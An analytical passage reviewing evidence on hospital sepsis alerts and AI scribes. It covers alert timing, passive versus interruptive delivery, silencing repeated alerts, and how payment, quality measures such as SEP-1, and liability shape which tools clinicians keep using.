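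*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the introduction of a sepsis alert for nurses in two San Diego emergency departments. The alert appears only when someone opens the patient's chart. An emergency doctor may be looking after 15 to 20 patients and may not open the right chart for some time, whereas nurses open charts often. The nurse decides whether to involve the doctor.

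Nurses closed only 5.9% of the alerts without giving a response, and in more than half of cases they selected "Will Notify MD Immediately". One possible reason is that the alerts went to nurses rather than doctors, but no group of doctors received the same alerts for comparison. Another is that each nurse received an average of only 1.65 alerts a month. The model, COMPOSER, also withholds a prediction when a patient looks too unlike those in its training data, which its developers report cut false alarms by 75%.

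The response a nurse selected was also associated with how soon the patient received antibiotics. For an 80-year-old man with typical illness scores, the researchers' model predicts a dose 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse chose to notify the doctor, and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. The researchers suggest that notification sped up treatment. But antibiotics came almost as early when the nurse selected "Sepsis Treatment/Workup in Progress", and reporting that treatment has already begun does not speed it up. The responses probably reflect, at least in part, how obvious the sepsis already was.

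Boussina and colleagues also report that the alert reduced deaths among sepsis patients by 1.9 percentage points. Mortality was 10.3% before the alert and 9.5% in the five months after it. The 1.9-point estimate compares the 9.5% with a statistical forecast that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without the alert, so more than half of the claimed benefit comes from the forecast rise. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

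One hospital in Brazil changed how it found and reported possible sepsis several times over ten years. Westphal, Pereira and colleagues (2018), in *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis*, report that the median time from triage to diagnosis was 19 hours 20 minutes at first and 12 hours 40 minutes when staff searched for cases by hand. It fell to 2 hours 10 minutes once an electronic alert went to the hospital's telephone service. The last change affected both how cases were found and who reported them, and sepsis care may have improved for other reasons over the decade.

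The shorter wait between order and dose at MetroHealth is still the best comparative evidence on whether it matters who receives the alert, but it is indirect. No study described here randomly sent the same sepsis alert to nurses for some patients and to doctors for others.

### When the alert arrives

Penda's engineers first considered running the model only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Running it while the clinician was still typing would have produced advice on unfinished notes, so they decided to run it when the clinician moved to another field. Penda also valued a quick answer above the subtler judgement of slower "reasoning" models, because clinicians could not use late advice.

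Khan and colleagues' rule-based pulmonary embolism calculator provides firmer evidence that timing matters. Doctors completed it far more often after the team changed when it appeared and which tests it allowed. This case is one of the few in which the tool's logic stayed the same while its place in the workflow changed.

A hospital can also limit alerts to patients who might miss recommended care. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, Leisman, Deng and colleagues tested a system that monitored patients with suspected sepsis and paged clinicians only when a patient was at risk of missing part of the care recommended within three hours. The hospital switched the messages on and off in alternate weeks. Among 1,377 at-risk patients, clinicians ordered all the recommended care for 29.6% when the messages were on and 21.1% when they were off, or one more complete set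 of orders for about every 12 patients. Mortality was nearly the same (8.4% with messages on and 8.3% with them off).

These messages could not prompt a doctor to start care that was already complete, which avoids one of the most common complaints about sepsis alerts. Even so, seven in ten patients did not get the full set of orders. Clinicians may have missed the message, disagreed with it or judged that the patient did not need every order.

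### Pop-up or passive mark

Passive flags worked at MetroHealth and, with TREWS, at the Johns Hopkins hospitals, while alerts that interrupted staff worked at San Diego and Penda. A passive flag seems to need someone who will look for it. MetroHealth placed its flag on a screen that staff already watched and also notified a pharmacist. Clinicians seldom completed Mann and colleagues' antibiotic calculator where its prompt was easy to overlook.

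Penda's traffic light combines the two and interrupts clinicians only for the most serious warnings. The first design had only red pop-ups, and clinicians would pause at a blank screen in case one was coming, so Penda added a green tick to show that they could carry on. Red warnings also became too frequent when the threshold required a fuller medical history than Penda's clinicians normally took, so Penda relaxed the standard.

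According to Tarabichi, a 2005 review by Kawamoto and colleagues linked the success of older tools to automatic alerts, delivery at the time and place of the decision, and recommendations rather than just assessments. A 2013 review by Roshanov and colleagues partly conflicts with this, finding that such tools did better when they did not present advice during charting or ordering, which is when Penda presents it. Both reviews compared different tools in different trials, so a feature may look helpful because better-run projects tended to include it.

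Roshanov and colleagues also found that tools requiring a reason for overriding the advice succeeded more often. Having to give a reason may make clinicians think again, or it may only add a click. The Pennsylvania clinician who selected "no suspected sepsis" just to clear the screen gave a reason each time. A hospital that records only the click can't tell whether a clinician acted on the advice or just acknowledged it. Penda could, because its software checked the notes again afterwards.

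### Silencing repeated alerts

Some repeated warnings are software faults that can be fixed without losing useful information. In an early version of AI Consult, acknowledging a red warning counted as leaving a field, which triggered another check of the unfinished notes and often another red warning. Engineers fixed this by making the software ignore acknowledgements.

Muting genuine repeats is a harder choice, and it has a different effect from stopping alerts for patients already under treatment. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 alerts, of which 130 are true, and staff have already begun treating 80 of the patients with true alerts and 120 of those with false ones.

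| | Alerts | True alerts | True alerts that are news | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No silencing | 1,000 | 130 | 50 | 13% |
| Mute half of all alerts evenly | 500 | 65 | 25 | 13% |
| Stop alerts for treated patients | 800 | 50 | 50 | 6% |

Muting alerts evenly halves the work and leaves the PPV unchanged. Losing the 25 alerts does no harm if they repeated warnings that staff had already acted on, but it may do a lot of harm if an earlier false alarm for the same patient had silenced them. Tuttle and colleagues suspected that the eight-hour mute they tested did this. Stopping alerts for treated patients keeps every alert that staff could learn something new from, but it halves the PPV by removing the easy cases. A hospital that judged the change by PPV would conclude that it had made the alert worse. Nurses might agree, since a larger share of the alerts they still saw would be false. Duke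 dropped its redundant calls in this way, but Sandhu and colleagues did not measure whether doctors then responded better to the remaining calls.

### A next step

Kawamoto and colleagues found in favour of recommendations, which suggests that an alert should include a next step. Most of the better-received tools pair alerts with an action. AI Consult proposes an action, TREWS lets doctors order treatment from the same page, and MetroHealth had agreed on its response before anyone saw a flag.

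*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes a children's health system where an alert interrupted nurses in two emergency departments and prompted staff to call a "sepsis huddle", a short team discussion of the patient. The average time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 minutes to 102, a borderline result, and children received their first dose of intravenous fluid 16.7 minutes sooner. Mortality fell from 6% to 4%, which could be due to chance. The model was less accurate than its vendor had reported, so better care did not depend on the advertised performance. But this was a before-and-after comparison that began in January 2021, when the pandemic was still changing which children came to hospital. The huddle was also introduced together with the alert, so a hospital might have gained as much by teaching nurses to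 call huddles on their own judgement.

Attaching an action to an alert also makes false alarms more disruptive, because a nurse can dismiss a pop-up in seconds but a huddle takes several people away from other patients. After the alert began, only 0.34% of visits to those departments involved sepsis. At that prevalence, even a model with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have a PPV of about 25%. If every alert led to a huddle, about three in four huddles would concern a child without sepsis.

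## Do time, payment and liability decide which tools last?

According to the cost and benefit account of abandonment, clinicians keep using a tool that saves them time, effort, money or legal risk, and neglect one that mainly helps the hospital or an insurer. A false alarm, for example, pulls staff away from other patients, while most of the tool's benefit goes to someone else. On this account, who bears the burden and who benefits matter more than whether anyone understands the model. Usage records for AI scribes, which draft visit notes from recorded conversations, support part of the account. Payment and liability explain hospitals' purchases better than they explain what clinicians do with the tools afterwards.

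### An hour of checking for one useful warning

| | Sepsis alert | AI scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the software | The hospital | The hospital, the practice or the clinician |
| Who spends time on it | The nurse or doctor who checks each alert | The clinician who corrects the draft |
| Who bears the legal risk | Partly the clinician who dismisses a true alert | Partly the clinician who signs a wrong note |
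| Who gains most | The patient, and the hospital's quality score | The clinician, who has less to write |

A simple calculation shows how the same alert can be a bargain for a hospital and a nuisance for its nurses. Suppose again that 130 of 1,000 alerts are true and that 50 of those tell staff something new. If each check takes three minutes, then

time per useful alert = 3 minutes × 1,000 ÷ 50 = 60 minutes.

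Suppose also that one useful alert in 20 saves a life. The hospital then uses 20 hours of staff time for each life saved, which few managers would refuse. A nurse who checks one alert per shift spends three minutes on it every shift but finds a useful one only every 20 shifts. She helps to save a life once in 400 shifts, probably without ever learning that the alert made the difference.

An explanation that shortened each check to two minutes would reduce the checking time to 40 minutes per useful alert, so explanations still have some value if time decides which tools last. But a hospital can also move the work by making the checks part of someone's job. When Duke did this, one nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that watching the sepsis screen was better than walking around the unit turning and cleaning patients. The checks replaced work that this nurse liked less, but the resulting phone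 calls only added to the emergency doctors' work.

### How much clinicians use scribes

The language model in an AI scribe is at least as hard to understand as a sepsis model, so clinicians should resist scribes if opacity itself puts them off. If they care more about what they gain and lose by using a tool, they should welcome scribes, because the person who corrects the draft note would otherwise have had to write it.

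Two randomised trials tested this kind of software in outpatient clinics. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a two-month trial in which researchers in Los Angeles assigned 238 doctors to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) describe a trial of a third product, Abridge, among 66 clinicians in Wisconsin. To take part, they had to be willing to use it.

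Usage records cover many more people. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who gained access to an AI scribe at five American academic centres with 6,772 who did not. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025) describes how Vanderbilt University Medical Center gave a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) covered 14 emergency departments in Virginia. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) followed 1,868 doctors in a network of six hospitals.

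| Study | Use | Time spent on notes |
|---|---|---|
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | DAX in 34% of visits, Nabla in 30% | Nabla 9.5% less, DAX no clear change |
| Afshar and Baumann | Median of 71% | About 20 minutes less per eight-hour day |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 43% of those with usage data used it for at least half their notes | 16 minutes less per eight hours of appointments |
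| Wright and colleagues | Half tried it; 20% of notes after ten weeks | Not measured |
| Kashiouris and colleagues | Half tried it; under 9% of notes | No difference in editing time |
| Aslim and colleagues | Nearly all tried it within 14 months; they kept 24–29% of drafts | Less |

Clinicians plainly did not reject scribes for being opaque. But outside the Wisconsin trial, with its willing participants, most used them for less than half of their notes. Adoption again looks much higher when measured by how many clinicians use a tool than by how often they use it. Aslim and colleagues call adoption "near-universal", but a doctor counted as an adopter after a single AI note. Use can also be very uneven among clinicians. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a department that used a scribe for 11.2% of eligible patients, where a tenth of the users accounted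 for 70.5% of that use.

Few American clinicians stopped using their scribe altogether. About a year after the emergency departments in Virginia introduced theirs, 202 of 414 clinicians were using it. Another 20 had dropped out, or 9% of those who had ever used it regularly. Most of the 202 used it for more than 40% of their notes, so use had grown since the first months, the opposite of what happens with alert fatigue. At Vanderbilt, 191 of the 1,223 clinicians who had tried the scribe (16%) did not use it in the last 30 days of the study.

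British general practitioners (GPs) report stopping more often. In *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026) surveyed 598 GPs online. Of the 376 who had ever used a scribe, 136 (36%) had stopped. Only 28% of former users had used a scribe built into their computer system, compared with 55% of current users, which fits the friction account. Among former users, 65% intended to use a scribe again and only 6% did not intend to, so stopping often did not mean rejecting the tool.

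Wright and colleagues list the reasons clinicians gave for using the Vanderbilt scribe little or not at all. Some found that correcting a draft took longer than writing a note their usual way. Others disliked the style, found errors, thought the patient's problems too complex for the software, or had no compatible phone. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* also complained about the length and accuracy of the drafts. The Vanderbilt list does not include complaints about not knowing how the model produced the text, although some clinicians there were reluctant to use AI for notes at all, and opacity could be part of the reason.

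### Minutes saved and effort saved

The cost and benefit account explains tool use less well when benefit is measured as time saved. In the Los Angeles trial, doctors used DAX slightly more than Nabla, although only Nabla measurably shortened their work on notes. In Virginia, clinicians who wrote notes both with and without the scribe spent a median of about 19 minutes editing a note with it and 18 without it, yet many kept using it.

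Clinicians may overestimate the time they save. Respondents to Vanderbilt's survey estimated that they saved six minutes per visit. For someone with 15 visits a day, that would be an hour and a half, several times the savings shown in usage records elsewhere. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most participants reported saving hours a week outside clinic, while software logs showed that the heaviest users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes.

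Doctors may also value something other than time. In Los Angeles, doctors' ratings of their workload fell by 40 points on a 400-point scale with DAX and by 32 with Nabla, though the second result was borderline. Typing less and listening more could make a day easier without making it shorter. Counting any feeling of relief as a benefit saves the account but makes it less useful, because it can then explain the use of any tool after the fact. To predict use, researchers would have to measure the relief first and then see who was still using the tool a year later.

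### A note can be checked against memory

Defenders of the opacity account have a good reply to the evidence from scribes. If a draft note records that the patient denied chest pain, the doctor was in the room and can usually remember whether that is true. Nobody can check from memory whether a sepsis score should have been 30. On this view, clinicians tolerate an opaque model when they can easily check its output, so the evidence from scribes doesn't apply to a risk score that they can't check.

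Some scribes also offer a kind of explanation. In Abridge, the product used in Wisconsin, in Virginia and by the doctors Aslim and colleagues studied, a clinician can select any part of the draft and see the passage of conversation it is based on. This gives a reason for each statement, which is more than most sepsis alerts offer, though it doesn't show how the model works.

However, memory is an imperfect check. In the Virginia emergency departments, clinicians finished notes written with the scribe an average of 21 hours after deciding whether to admit or discharge the patient. Doctors in the Los Angeles trial reported that clinically significant errors occurred "occasionally". In the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, doctors left 80% to 90% of the text unchanged in the drafts they kept. That could mean the drafts needed few changes or that the doctors didn't read them closely.

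AI scribes are a poor test of whether missing explanations make clinicians stop using a tool, because scribes seldom contradict a doctor's diagnosis. Explanations are most likely to matter during disagreements, which is when the radiologists observed by Lebovitz and colleagues most wanted reasons. Scribes do show that many clinicians will put up with errors, editing and a model they can't understand in return for some relief from their own work.

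### Does use follow payment?

American insurers pay for many medical services by billing code, so claims show how often clinicians bill for certain AI tools. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) searched for the codes that cover AI procedures. The Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 500 AI devices by then, but Wu and colleagues found only two uses with more than 10,000 claims each: assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease.

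This is weaker evidence for the influence of payment than it may seem. The researchers used billing codes to find the tools, so every tool in the analysis had one, but most still saw little use, so a code is evidently not enough. Use was also much more likely in richer and metropolitan areas and in those with an academic medical centre. The same codes apply across the country, so they cannot explain that pattern, but having the money to buy equipment and the staff to run it might.

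Medicare claims up to 2023 also show growing use of AI, according to Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*. But Medicare paid only about a third of the claims that radiologists submitted for AI software between 2018 and 2023, according to AuntMinnie's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*. Radiologists therefore often used AI without payment from Medicare, though they may have expected to be paid when they ran the software.

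Payment can also follow use. New procedures in the United States usually start with a temporary code, which lets the American Medical Association track how widely doctors use them. Radiology Business' *Radiology dominates FDA-cleared AI, but reimbursement lags far behind* explains that a specialty society can ask for a permanent code only after enough use and published evidence. Newer radiology AI has just two permanent codes, one for estimating blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan and one for analysing the plaque in them. Tools with permanent codes could therefore be heavily used even if payment did not lead any doctors to use them.

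Medicare recently created a billing code, G0680, for software that looks for calcium in the heart's arteries and aortic valve on chest scans, and Fierce Healthcare reports that health systems are exploring such screening. The change allows a cleaner test of whether payment affects use, since researchers could compare the software's use before and after the code, and with that of similar software that still has none. Even a sharp rise would mainly show that hospitals had begun to run the software, because a claim doesn't record whether a doctor read the result or changed the patient's treatment.

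Savings also influence what hospitals buy. Vanderbilt recovered about 40% of the cost of its AI scribe by dropping contracts for remote human scribes and relying less on human scribes in its clinics. In Wisconsin, the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million. A hospital might keep paying for an AI scribe because of these savings, but they do not go to the doctor who decides whether to switch it on.

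Doctors' own pay could have more influence on which tools they use with patients. Many American doctors earn bonuses based on work relative value units, which measure the amount and complexity of the care they bill for. Aslim and colleagues report that these units rose by about 20% when doctors gained access to the scribe. But they also put the gain at 35 units a month on an average of 226.8, which is about 15%. Doctors saw five or six more patients a month and billed about three more visits at the higher levels of complexity. The researchers argue that fuller notes recorded care that doctors had always given, but billing data alone cannot rule out that the notes merely justified higher bills.

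Rotenstein and colleagues found a much smaller effect, half an extra visit a week and $167 a month in additional revenue per clinician. So small a gain seems an unlikely reason to use a scribe. Vanderbilt did not ask clinicians to see more patients in return for access, and half of them tried the scribe anyway. None of these studies changed clinicians' pay while keeping the software the same, so they cannot show how much pay affects use.

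### Why a hospital may want an alert that its doctors don't

For sepsis alerts, the financial incentive applies to the hospital. SEP-1, the Medicare quality measure, covers patients with severe sepsis or septic shock. A hospital gets credit for a patient only if staff complete every required step on time, including a lactate test, blood cultures and antibiotics within three hours. This rule is hard to satisfy. If staff completed each of five steps 87% of the time, independently of the others, they would complete all five for only about half of their patients. Sandhu and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis in which 49% of patients received all the care that SEP-1 requires.

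A hospital scored on SEP-1 has good reason to install a sepsis alert, even an inaccurate one. The measure excludes patients without sepsis, so false alarms don't lower the score, however much of the nurses' time they take. An alert about a patient who has already been diagnosed can still raise the score by reminding staff of a missing blood culture, but to the doctor who made the diagnosis it is a redundant interruption. Even clinicians who care a great deal about sepsis may therefore see little point in an alert that improves the hospital's score.

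This would explain why hospitals keep alerts that their doctors dismiss, and it fits what Khan and Schnipper heard from the people who maintain alerts in Boston, but it is still an inference about motives. SEP-1 cannot be the only reason hospitals install alerts, since Westphal and colleagues describe a Brazilian hospital that developed one without pressure from Medicare. To isolate SEP-1's effect, researchers could compare hospitals that had more to lose from a poor score with those that had less, and check separately whether clinicians in the first group responded to more alerts.

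### Fear of the alert that proves right

Ignoring an alert leaves a record. If the patient turns out to have sepsis, a lawyer can point to the time of the warning. Following a false alert carries some risk too, because unnecessary antibiotics can harm a patient, but failing to treat a deadly infection is the more obvious ground for a lawsuit. Fear of liability should therefore make clinicians respond to more alerts but also wish the hospital had not installed the tool.

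When Sepsis Watch began at Duke, nurses found that emergency doctors feared being sued. One nurse recalled doctors asking who the nurses were and whether the calls had something to do with a lawsuit. The doctors worried that a patient they decided not to treat might develop sepsis and sue for malpractice. Relations improved as the programme became familiar. The nurses were reporting what doctors had told them, and the interviews do not show that any doctor prescribed antibiotics for fear of a lawsuit.

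One Duke doctor described imagining the Sepsis Watch nurses watching from upstairs, and thought this made doctors more vigilant. If so, some of the programme's benefit could have come from doctors knowing they were being watched, regardless of what the model predicted.

In the survey of British GPs, 28% of the 136 former scribe users cited medicolegal and liability issues as a reason for stopping, second only to a lack of support from their practice (32%). Just 10% said they had seen too little benefit. In June 2025, NHS England, which runs England's health service, had told GPs to stop using scribes that did not meet its standards and reminded them that liability lay with the user or the practice. Only 9% gave an official request to stop as a reason, but the warning may also have made practices less willing to support the software.

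These answers are the GPs' own explanations, and an AI scribe carries a different risk from a sepsis alert. A GP who fears liability may abandon the scribe and type the note, whereas a nurse with the same fear may click on every warning because the hospital has made the alert compulsory.
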